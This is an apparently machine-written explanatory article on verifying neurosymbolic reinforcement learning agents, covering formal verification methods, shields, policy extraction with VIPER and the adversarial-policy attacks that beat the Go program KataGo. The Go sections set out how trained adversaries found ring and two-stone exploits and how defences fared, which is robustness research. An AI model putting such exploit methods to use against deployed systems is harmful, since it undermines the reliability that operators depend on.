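# Verifying and validating neurosymbolic reinforcement learning as models grow and enter industry

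## Neurosymbolic reinforcement learning, verification and validation explained

Neurosymbolic reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that builds systems which learn to act by trial and error and combine a neural network with a component written in explicit symbols. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Most current agents store that behaviour in a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, and nobody can tell what the agent will do just by reading those parameters. People can read the symbolic component, which may be a set of rules, a program, an automaton (a finite diagram of states with labelled transitions between them) or a planner. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet,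 counts a system as neurosymbolic only if its symbolic structures have well-defined semantics and take a direct part in learning or inference, so a network that merely retrieves documents or calls an outside tool does not qualify.

When people can read a component of an agent, they may be able to check the agent before anyone relies on it. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation means showing that the specification and the system fit the real task and its conditions. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Acharya, Raza and colleagues (2023) found that methods for both were lacking, even as the models grew and spread across industries.

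### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually write a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in and A the set of actions open to the agent. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking it. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value. A policy π is the function by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and learning aims at the policy with the highest expected value of

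r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there.

For a car approaching a junction, the state comprises its position and speed, the colour of the light and the positions of other vehicles, and the actions are braking and accelerating. P covers the physics of the car and the behaviour of other drivers. R might give a small reward for progress and a large penalty for a collision. The designers seldom know P, but reinforcement learning can do without it, because the agent can sample trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from the road or, more often, from a simulator, and use them to estimate the long-run reward of each action. Proving what the car will do over time, however, requires an environment model, which is a mathematical description of how the world responds. Proof is further complicated because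 the car receives a camera image instead of the state itself, and a neural network computes a score for each action from that image.

Agents of this kind learn slowly when rewards are rare. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed in *SDRL* that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, typically needed several million samples and still could not learn the long sequences of actions in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, fetches a key and opens a door. This difficulty motivated much of the work on symbolic components, while safety motivated only some of it.

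### Three ways of joining the parts

Acharya and colleagues classify the systems by which part helps which, using a scheme from Yu and co-authors' 2021 survey of neurosymbolic AI in general.

In *learning for reasoning*, a neural network turns images or text into symbols, or narrows the range of possibilities, before a symbolic system selects an answer or action. Acharya and colleagues put *Detect, Understand, Act* (Mitchener, Tuckey and colleagues, 2022) in this category. It describes a system built for Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tasks from research on animal cognition. The first stage finds the objects in the camera image and records them as facts in a logic program. The second stage contains rules with penalties attached, and a solver combines these with the facts to pick the best *option*, a skill that runs over many time steps until it reaches a sub-goal or times out. A neural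 network, trained beforehand with deep reinforcement learning, then carries out the option by issuing the individual turns and movements.

A program for learning logical rules derived the selection rules from seven training examples. On the 900 tests of a 2019 competition, the system set the best result in seven categories and beat the average of the top ten entries in four more. However, it fits the class only loosely. Under the definition, neural networks come first and supply the symbols, but this system detects objects with traditional computer vision and uses neural networks only at the end, to act.

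In *reasoning for learning*, the network chooses the actions, and symbolic knowledge guides its training or limits its choices. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach to tasks whose reward is rare and depends on history. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the door opens only if the player already has the key, so the avatar's position alone does not determine whether walking on will bring a reward. DeepSynth collects traces of the agent's exploration and synthesises from them a compact automaton that captures the order of the intermediate goals. It then adds the automaton to the state description, which gives the network the history it needs to learn the task one stage at a time. Hasanbeig and colleagues found that training took two orders of magnitude fewer iterations than with existing approaches.

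In *learning-reasoning* each part feeds the other. Acharya and colleagues list a single system under this heading, the one that Lyu and colleagues built from a planner, a controller and a meta-controller. A person first writes down rough causal rules of the domain: what each action requires and what it changes. From these the planner computes a sequence of subtasks, such as reaching the ladder and then taking the key. The controller learns a neural sub-policy for each subtask and earns an internal reward for achieving it. The meta-controller measures how reliably each sub-policy succeeds and estimates from this a value ρ(s, a) for attempting subtask a in symbolic state s. These values go back to the planner, which scores a plan Π as

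quality(Π) = Σ ρ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

and looks for a plan that scores strictly higher than the last. Untried subtasks start with a very high value, which draws the planner towards them; those that the networks fail to learn lose value and drop out of later plans. Lyu and colleagues proved that the plan converges to an optimal one, on condition that the meta-controller's estimates converge.

The loop also requires a function that determines, for any screen image, whether a statement such as "the avatar is on the ladder" is true. Lyu and colleagues assume that this function exists and has already been trained. The correspondence between a symbol inside the system and the thing in the world it stands for is called grounding, and every conclusion of the planner depends on it.

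The three labels describe which way information flows, and a small change in how the components are connected can change a system's label. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*, demonstrate this with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation. If the shield corrects the network's choice afterwards, the agent is classed as learning for reasoning. If the network also learns of the correction, the agent is classed as learning-reasoning. If the shield uses the same rules to remove unsafe actions before the network chooses, the agent is classed as reasoning for learning. The two surveys share two authors but classify REVEL, a framework that trains an agent behind a symbolic safety policy, differently. Acharya and colleagues put it under learning for reasoning, and Renkhoff and colleagues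 under learning-reasoning. For someone who wants a proof, the label probably matters less than which component determines the final action.

### A car with two networks and a rule

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, study a car in which two neural networks receive the same dashcam image. The detector reports whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front. The selector chooses between braking and accelerating. The symbolic part consists of two constraints:

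red light or car in front ⇒ brake

accelerate ⇔ not brake

Either report requires the car to brake, and the car always either brakes or accelerates, never both. Two reports and one choice give eight combinations, and the constraints forbid the three in which the car accelerates despite at least one report.

Manginas and colleagues trained both networks by supervised learning on labelled video frames, without any reward. The same structure works for reinforcement learning if the selector is a policy that learns from driving. Engineers can then check the selector against the rule as a specification, or build the rule into the car as a shield that changes "accelerate" to "brake" whenever the detector reports a hazard.

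Verifying the car means proving that it obeys the rule for every image in a stated set: if the detector reports a hazard, the car brakes. Such a proof covers infinitely many images, which test driving cannot do. But the proof is only about what the detector reports, not what is on the road. If the detector misses a stopped lorry, both reports are negative, the rule permits acceleration, and the car drives into the lorry without breaking its specification.

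Validation has to show that the detector recognizes real cars, in rain and at dusk as well as at noon, and that the rule is the right one, because the proof covers neither. Renkhoff and colleagues describe validation as ensuring that a system delivers the desired result with sufficient accuracy, while verification checks the design and implementation against the requirements.

One problem with this rule is that a car that never moves obeys it perfectly. Taken literally, it also requires the car to brake behind any vehicle on a motorway. In the data that Manginas and colleagues used, however, "car in front" means a car that has stopped, and the action labels record whether the camera car is standing or moving forward, regardless of whether the driver is braking. The rule is sensible enough for town traffic with these meanings, but not with the everyday ones. A proof gives the same result with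 either set of meanings, because it operates on the symbols without regard to what they stand for.

Those data also cannot show whether the rule is right. The 3,143 frames come from 22 videos, and Manginas and colleagues kept only frames that already conformed to the constraints. This selection would have removed any scene in which the car correctly drove on with a red light in view, for instance a light that governed another lane. On similarly filtered held-out frames, the detector reached an accuracy of 97.2 per cent and the selector 96.3 per cent, which is validation evidence for the two networks under the conditions of the videos.

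### What a verifier guarantees

Renkhoff and colleagues compare verification and validation with a distinction in logic. The argument "all dogs are animals, and all animals are birds, so all dogs are birds" is valid, even though its second premise is false. Logicians call an argument sound only if it is valid and its premises are true, so soundness in this sense corresponds to validation. People who build verifiers instead call a verifier *sound* if it never declares a false property proven, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample.

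Bound propagation computes guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs from ranges for its inputs. It is sound because it never gives false assurance, but incomplete because it sometimes gives no answer. Suppose that the selector brakes whenever its score for braking exceeds its score for accelerating, and consider all images that differ from a given frame with a red light by at most some small amount in each pixel. If the score for braking lies between 1.2 and 2.0 and the score for accelerating between −0.5 and 0.9, the computation has proved that the car brakes on every one of these images. If the range for accelerating is instead −0.5 to 1.4, the two ranges overlap and the question stays open. The car may accelerate on at least one of these images, or the computed ranges may be wider than the true ones.

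Exact methods avoid the second outcome but can require too much computation. Manginas and colleagues describe the solver-based verifiers in earlier neurosymbolic work as sound and complete but often impractical, since the exact problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case). Some tools reach completeness by splitting the set of inputs into ever smaller regions until the ranges no longer overlap, which can also take exponentially many steps. Testing guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. It can find a counterexample, but a thousand drives without a failure don't prove that the system will handle the next image correctly. Soundness is the property a safety case cannot do without, because an undecided verdict causes delay, while a false proof may put an unsafe car on the road.

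### Single decisions and whole journeys

The properties so far concern one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines this step-wise verification using a policy f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if and only if some x in X has f(x) in Y. In the paper's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, X contains all sensor readings within a bounded distance of the nominal one, and Y contains the outputs that select "forward". The definition does not use the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process, so engineers can apply ordinary tools for neural networks without describing the environment.

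One such tool is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a logical formula over numbers and other data types. The formula can encode, for example, the network, the set X and the condition that the output is unsafe. The solver finds values that make the formula true, here an image on which the car misbehaves, or shows that no such values exist, which proves the property.

Closed-loop verification, which Marzari and colleagues call multi-step, examines the policy and its environment together. Given a set X₀ of initial states and a set of unsafe states, such as collisions, it checks that no trajectory from X₀ enters an unsafe state after any number of steps.

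A proof that each decision follows a rule does not show that a whole journey is safe. Suppose the car's detector is flawless up to 30 metres, the selector provably brakes on every positive report, and full braking reduces speed by 8 metres per second every second. Stopping from speed v then takes v²/16 metres. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres and stops in time. On an empty road, however, the detector reports nothing, the rule permits acceleration, and a policy rewarded for progress accelerates the car to 25 metres per second. If a stopped car then comes into range, the selector brakes at once, but the moving car needs 39 metres to stop and has only 30, so it hits the stopped car at about 12 metres per second. Every decision followed the rule, but the earlier decisions to accelerate had led to a state from which neither action was safe.

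A policy can also fail gradually, because its actions determine which states it meets next, and so which images it receives. In supervised learning, the images come from a fixed source whatever the network answers. If the selector brakes slightly late on one frame, the car ends up slightly closer to the vehicle ahead, and the next image is a little further from the frames the engineers used in their proof. Outside the regions around those frames, the proof doesn't cover the selector's next choice, which may be worse. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety over a long horizon, because the errors compound.

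Closed-loop verification would have detected the speeding car. It would also have suggested a fix, which is to keep the speed below about 21.9 metres per second so that the car can stop within the detector's 30-metre range. But the calculation depends on the braking rate, the detector's range and an assumption about how other vehicles behave, and an error in any of these can invalidate the guarantee. The number of states to examine also rises steeply with each vehicle and variable added to the description.

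The classic tool for such questions is the model checker. It takes a model of the system's states and transitions, along with a specification, often written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". It examines all reachable states and either confirms that the specification holds or returns a run of the system that violates it. For models with probabilities, it can return the probability that the specification holds.

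## The evidence that checking methods have fallen behind the models

Model checkers and SMT solvers both predate neurosymbolic reinforcement learning. When Acharya and colleagues called for better checking methods in 2023, they cited two works from 2010 as needing expansion. These were DIVINE, a model checker that divides its search among many processors, and SMT-LIB, a standard language for writing problems for SMT solvers. Acharya and colleagues don't explain how either should be expanded. The answer isn't obvious for SMT-LIB, because extending the language would let people write new kinds of problems without enabling solvers to solve them.

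The survey devotes one paragraph to its claim that the models are growing and spreading while checking methods lag behind. It attributes the growth to the wish to deploy the models in larger scenarios, and the lack of methods to the relative novelty of the field. It gives no figure or citation for the growth or the spread. Elsewhere it describes all three families of model as being in their initial stages, which is hard to reconcile with wide industrial use.

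The evidence for a lack of methods is a little better, but still thin. The survey's tables list 22 works, of which only two appear under verification. VIPER extracts a decision tree from a trained network, and REVEL is the framework with a symbolic safety policy. Acharya and colleagues also cite a paper that formalises traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections. But their tables sort each work by its main purpose, so the count misses some relevant research. For example, Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning appears under policy design, although Acharya and colleagues note that symbolic tools can verify the policies it produces. The tables also include only a selection of notable works. They suggest that few researchers had made verification their main aim by 2023, but they can't show how many usable methods existed.

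### Whether the models have grown

A neurosymbolic agent can grow in its network, its symbolic component or the task it handles. Acharya and colleagues tabulate the network type, form of symbolic knowledge, learning algorithm and state and action spaces of 22 works, but not their parameter counts. The largest state description they quantify has 193 dimensions. Half of the works appeared in 2021 or 2022 and the other half in the previous five years, according to the dates in their reference list. If the selection is representative, researchers were publishing more, but that doesn't mean their models were getting larger.

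KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, has grown since 2019. It combines a neural network with a tree search, as does AlphaGo Zero, which Acharya and colleagues count among their 22 works. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2019 version beat two earlier strong programs after training equivalent to 513 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The strongest network at the time of the paper's main experiments had taken more than 15,000 such days. It had 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each, while a network released in May 2023 had 60 blocks with 320 channels. If each block contains the usual two three-by-three convolutions, the number of weights in those blocks rose from about 47 million to about 111 million. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues let KataGo examine ten million nodes of the search tree before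 each move.

Research on other neurosymbolic agents still uses much smaller problems. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) tested an agent on two gridworlds, which are simulated floor plans divided into square cells. In one, the agent delivers coffee and mail or patrols rooms in an office of 9 by 12 cells. In the other, it sees a window of 7 by 7 cells, with three values for each cell, and must find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

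Deep reinforcement learning often fails to generalise beyond small training scenarios, even on standard benchmarks. To address this, Veronese and colleagues have an agent learn logical rules in small grids and use them to guide its training in larger ones, which have more cells and objects and require longer plans. One rule is to pick up a key that has the same colour as the door. The rules make the recommended actions more likely when the agent explores at random, and rescale the network's scores when the agent follows its network. A confidence parameter limits the rules' influence, since some may be wrong.

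Marzari and colleagues also write that policies have become larger and more expressive, making verification harder. Their own benchmarks, however, use fully connected networks for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They also point to a change in architecture that may matter more than size. Many verifiers rely on the network being linear within each of many small regions, but transformers, the networks behind language models, use operations called attention and softmax that don't meet this condition. An agent built on a language model would therefore be harder to verify than a conventional network with the same number of parameters.

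The claim that models are growing is true of Go programs, but Acharya and colleagues did not show that it holds for neurosymbolic agents in general. Parameter counts listed by date, along with the sizes of the rules or programs attached to each network, would test it properly.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

As evidence that verification has fallen behind, Acharya and colleagues note that humans had recently beaten Go programs of a kind that otherwise dominated grandmasters. Their only source is a news report from February 2023. Wang and colleagues did the research behind that report, training a second program to exploit weaknesses in the Go program KataGo.

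In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, competing to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations. On each visit, it follows the tree of moves to a new position, evaluates that position with the network and updates the scores of the moves that led there. The program trains by playing against itself, and the network learns to predict the move the search favors and the winner of the game.

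Wang and colleagues gave their attacking program, the adversary, no special moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read the network's weights. They started it from random weights and trained it only on its own moves in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program is built to assume its opponent plays as it does. Because a random player would almost always lose to KataGo, training began against an early, weaker version. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, training moved on to a harder opponent, first stronger versions and then versions with more search.

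The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, KataGo received no points for an area that still contained a few enemy stones. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that was unconditionally its own. With this rule in place, the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test, and KataGo's general strength hardly changed.

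They repeated the attack against the protected program. The second adversary used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and found a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human.

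More search helped but did not remove the weakness. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the adversary won 82 per cent of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72 per cent of 50 at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on expensive consumer hardware, so this defence is impractical for most users.

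The adversary plays poor Go and loses to amateurs. But a Go expert on the research team learned the method from its games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. People have also used the ring attack against several other leading programs, so the weakness isn't limited to one set of weights.

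### Three defences and the attacks that followed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even at only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a variant of the same attack.

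In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two defences of their own. They trained new adversaries against each, and the table gives the results.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
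| Training on ring positions, network of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defence | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

All these settings exceed the 64 visits at which Tseng and colleagues consider the 2023 network superhuman. The vision transformer needs more search to play well, but they estimate it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, half the number in the table.

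In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Giving the network correct symbolic information evidently did not ensure that the network used it.

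In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the hardened KataGo. Each new defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits, but the next adversary usually found another kind of ring. These rings look only slightly different to a human, and none is much harder to defend against than another. The defence did make KataGo harder to attack. The separately trained adversary, which was very strong at 512 visits, won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096. But finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited the number of rounds.

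Tseng and colleagues used the transformer to test one explanation for the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local test of whether a group is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

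### What a verifier could have proved

A Go program of this kind counts as neurosymbolic under the definition by Mättas, Järv and Tammet. Its search tree has exact semantics, since each node is a board position and each branch a legal move, and the program uses the search in both training and play. Acharya and colleagues class AlphaGo Zero as learning for reasoning. Their table lists its knowledge base as a decision tree, which is misleading because a decision tree is a fixed set of tests, while the program builds a new search tree for every move. The search tree also contains no knowledge about which groups are safe. That judgement comes from the network, where Wang and colleagues traced the difference between ring and non-ring positions to a few channels in one layer. The attacks are therefore mainly evidence about neural networks, but they also show that errors in the network that evaluates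 positions can cause an exact symbolic search to go wrong.

It is less clear what anyone should have asked a verifier to prove. The obvious property is that no opponent can exploit the program. Game theorists measure this by the program's exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here u(σ, π) is the expected result of an opponent σ against the program π, and v is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Any trained adversary gives a lower bound on the exploitability, but a guarantee needs an upper bound, which requires reasoning about every possible opponent. Wang and colleagues note that exact calculation is feasible only in some small games, whereas Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states. It is also unrealistic to expect zero exploitability, since that would mean perfect play.

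The rule about passing is a more practical specification because it concerns a single decision, its terms are exact, and engineers can enforce it in a few lines of code. Wang and colleagues did this, in effect adding a shield. The shield stopped the first attack completely but had no effect on the second, because the rule doesn't mention rings.

A specification against the ring attack would be harder to write. Requiring that KataGo never lose a group of more than 30 stones if some legal move would save it would forbid good moves, because strong players sometimes give up a large group for a greater gain elsewhere. The requirement may also apply too late, since the decisive mistake can occur many moves before the capture. A better version would require the network to detect several moves ahead that a group is in danger. To check this, the verifier would need its own correct method for deciding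 whether large groups are safe, and it would have to follow many lines of play.

Before the attack, nobody had a reason to write such a requirement. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. The idea for the property came from the counterexample. Acharya and colleagues present the episode as a gap in verification, but a faster solver would not have closed it, because nobody had specified the property to check.

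By contrast, Renkhoff and colleagues concluded that no existing test framework applied to AlphaGo Zero, and that robustness was not a priority for it because targeted manipulation would be "unlikely and futile". They wrote that the only way to test it was to let it play more games against itself. Their survey appeared in 2024, after Wang and colleagues had published attacks on programs with the same basic design. Wang and colleagues also report that another group beat a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, in 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent at 800 visits. Self-play is an especially poor test here, because KataGo had played itself throughout its training without correcting the error.

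### Whether the field is new or the problem is hard

Acharya and colleagues believe the methods are lacking because the field is new. If they are right, the gap should close as researchers adapt existing tools. Renkhoff and colleagues give this explanation some support. They found tools for many separate parts of neurosymbolic systems but only a few test frameworks for whole systems, and they also attribute this shortage to the field being new.

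Their example of a system that divides neatly into neural and logical parts is DeepProbLog, in which a neural network recognises handwritten digits and a logic program adds them up. Testers can probe the network with deliberately altered images. They can also check the logic, because the program reduces each query to a formula of propositional logic, whose variables are either true or false. Testers can check any such formula with a truth table, but a table for 30 variables has about a billion rows. First-order logic can also make statements about all objects of a kind, and no single algorithm can decide the validity of every first-order formula.

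Checking the parts separately does not show what happens when the network misreads a digit and the symbolic part then adds it correctly. Renkhoff and colleagues see more promise in using the symbolic part to check or constrain the network, which they believe could make testing and verification considerably easier. But most of their examples are of making a system more interpretable or blocking unsafe actions, without measurements of how much easier verification becomes. They also suggest that an approximate check of the symbolic part might be enough when it only supports the network, because neural networks usually cope well with noise. The Go results are a reason for caution, since a network that tolerates random errors can still fail when an opponent chooses its inputs.

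Marzari and colleagues offer a rival explanation, describing the verification of reinforcement learning as "not merely a scaling problem but a conceptual one". Their survey deals mostly with ordinary neural policies. Deep reinforcement learning is an older and much larger field than neurosymbolic reinforcement learning, yet it also lacks rigorous guarantees, which counts against novelty as the main cause.

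The conceptual problem is to define what correct behaviour means when it depends on history and on other agents. Suppose that the car from the previous section has a network with memory. Whether it brakes now depends on the current image o and on an internal state h, which summarises what it has seen so far. Marzari and colleagues define a violation as

f(h, o) ∈ Y for some h ∈ H*

where Y again contains the unsafe outputs and H* contains only the internal states that a real history could produce. Nobody has a practical way of computing H* exactly. If the verifier considers too many states, it may report failures that no journey could cause. If it leaves some out, it may miss a real one. Several cars together raise a further question. Each may choose an action that is safe by its own rule, and two of them may still steer into the same gap. Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem when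 checks on individual agents are enough to guarantee the safety of a team.

The available tools are consistent with this account. Most methods in their overview check single decisions, and only three cover many steps. Closed-loop verification has no standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling the environment, its uncertainty and the requirements over time. But they also call scalability the dominant bottleneck, so better definitions alone would not be enough. The field's novelty may explain why few people have built test frameworks specifically for neurosymbolic systems, but not why older fields face the same difficulties.

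Marzari and colleagues are also less hopeful than Renkhoff and colleagues about what a symbolic component can contribute. They consider safety certificates from control theory, such as barrier functions. A barrier function assigns a number to every state, and the system stays within a safe region as long as the controller never lets that number cross a fixed threshold. Where engineers can derive the function from known physics, it gives a strong guarantee over an entire run. In many reinforcement learning problems they can't, so they train a second neural network to represent the function and then have to verify that network as well.

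## Proving properties of a small symbolic policy instead of the network

Engineers can train a neural network on the task, convert what it has learned into a decision tree, a program or a plan, and then verify and deploy that policy instead of the network.

One argument for this approach is that engineers may need a network to find a good policy but not to represent it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) cites earlier work suggesting that deep networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. The paper's own results on cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, fit this explanation. A three-node decision tree copied from a trained network reached a reward of 200 out of 200, while an older method that trains a tree directly reached only 104 after 200,000 practice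 runs.

The other argument for a small symbolic policy is that existing tools can verify it. Each test in a decision tree compares one number with a threshold, so the states that lead to a given leaf form a box, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in that box. A solver can work with these boxes directly. If it finds a fault, an engineer can see which leaf caused it and change that leaf. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write that the growing complexity that made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how far anyone can trust them. A small policy avoids this limit if it performs well enough.

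### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

VIPER, the extraction algorithm by Bastani and colleagues, starts from a trained network, called the oracle, and the oracle's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the oracle. V(s) is the expected total reward when the oracle also chooses the first action. VIPER then proceeds as follows.

1. Run the oracle in the environment and record each state it visits, along with the action it chooses there.
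2. Give each recorded state the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), and draw a new training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights.
3. Fit a decision tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm for learning trees from labelled examples.
4. Run the new tree in the environment, label each state it visits with the action the oracle would have chosen, and add these to the records.
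5. Return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in cross-validation.

Step 4 comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER, and deals with the gradual drift described earlier for the car. A tree that makes small mistakes reaches states the oracle never visits, so it needs examples of what to do there.

VIPER adds the weighting in step 2, which measures how much reward the worst action would lose. Suppose the car's network assigns a value of 10 to braking and −90 to accelerating when a stopped car is ahead, but 9 and 10 on an empty road. The weights are then 100 and 1. If both situations are equally common in the records, the new training set contains the dangerous one a hundred times as often, and CART will use the tree's limited number of tests mainly to get that one right.

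Bastani and colleagues show with an artificial example why counting mistakes is not enough. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward lies just off the corridor near its left end, where the agent has to turn. A slightly smaller reward lies at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in every state except the one where it should turn, so it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. The first policy scores better on DAGGER's measure, the share of states with the wrong action, while the second scores better on the weighted measure.

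They also prove a bound on the reward lost through imitation. The bound grows in proportion to the number of time steps T if the policy is accurate in the critical states, whereas the bound for DAGGER can grow with T². The proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so it does not strictly cover VIPER. This limits confidence that the tree will perform well, but it doesn't affect later proofs about the tree, since these depend only on the finished tree.

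The weighting also keeps the trees small. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to score the maximum of 21 points in the Atari game Pong, while DAGGER's needed 7,967. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to tasks with several agents.

### Checking the extracted trees

Bastani and colleagues carried out their most complete proof on a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the bottom. They set out to prove that the paddle never misses. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity, and one for the paddle's position. Within each region of the state space, the ball's motion and the tree's action each follow a fixed linear formula.

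Because a game can last indefinitely, the researchers proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen must return there within 40 steps. Each return starts a new stretch of play, so the result covers a game of any length. They wrote the motion, the tree and the negation of this property as one formula and gave it to Z3, an SMT solver. Any solution to the formula would be a game that the tree loses.

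Z3 found a counterexample for the 31-node decision tree, which had played perfectly in testing. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues studied this case and found two ways to fix the failure. They could add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the faulty region, or make the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the paddle never misses, assuming the ball keeps a minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds.

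The table shows the trees from four tasks. Half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Reward, tree | Reward, network | Property proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Paddle never misses (after repair) | under 5 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Same action near each of five states | under 3 s per state |
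| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None | – |

The cart-pole proof uses a linear approximation of the physics and covers only ten steps, although the tree earned its reward over much longer runs. Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that the controller is stable, meaning that it brings the pole back towards upright after a small disturbance. The tree and the network both had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. The researchers then extracted a new tree, with a linear formula at each leaf, from a classical controller designed for stability. They proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree is stable within a small region around the upright position, using a polynomial approximation of the physics.

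For Atari Pong they had no environment model, so they could only check single decisions. Starting from a given state, they computed the distance to the box of inputs covered by each leaf with a different action. The shortest of these distances is exactly how far the inputs can change before the action does. They compared this method with Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier for neural networks, which took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states and did not finish the other within an hour.

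This comparison favours the tree, but it is indirect because VIPER's oracle for Atari Pong works from screen images. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on the same few input numbers the tree uses and ran Reluplex on that. Reluplex also dates from 2017, so its times are weak evidence of how fast newer network verifiers are.

Short programs are an alternative to trees. Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, which Verma and co-authors introduced in 2018, searches a restricted language for a program that imitates a trained network. Bastani and colleagues object that networks outperform these programs even on cart-pole, and that the method was meant to make policies readable rather than to verify them. Two of the method's inventors later worked on a project that aimed at verification.

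### Keeping a policy safe while it learns

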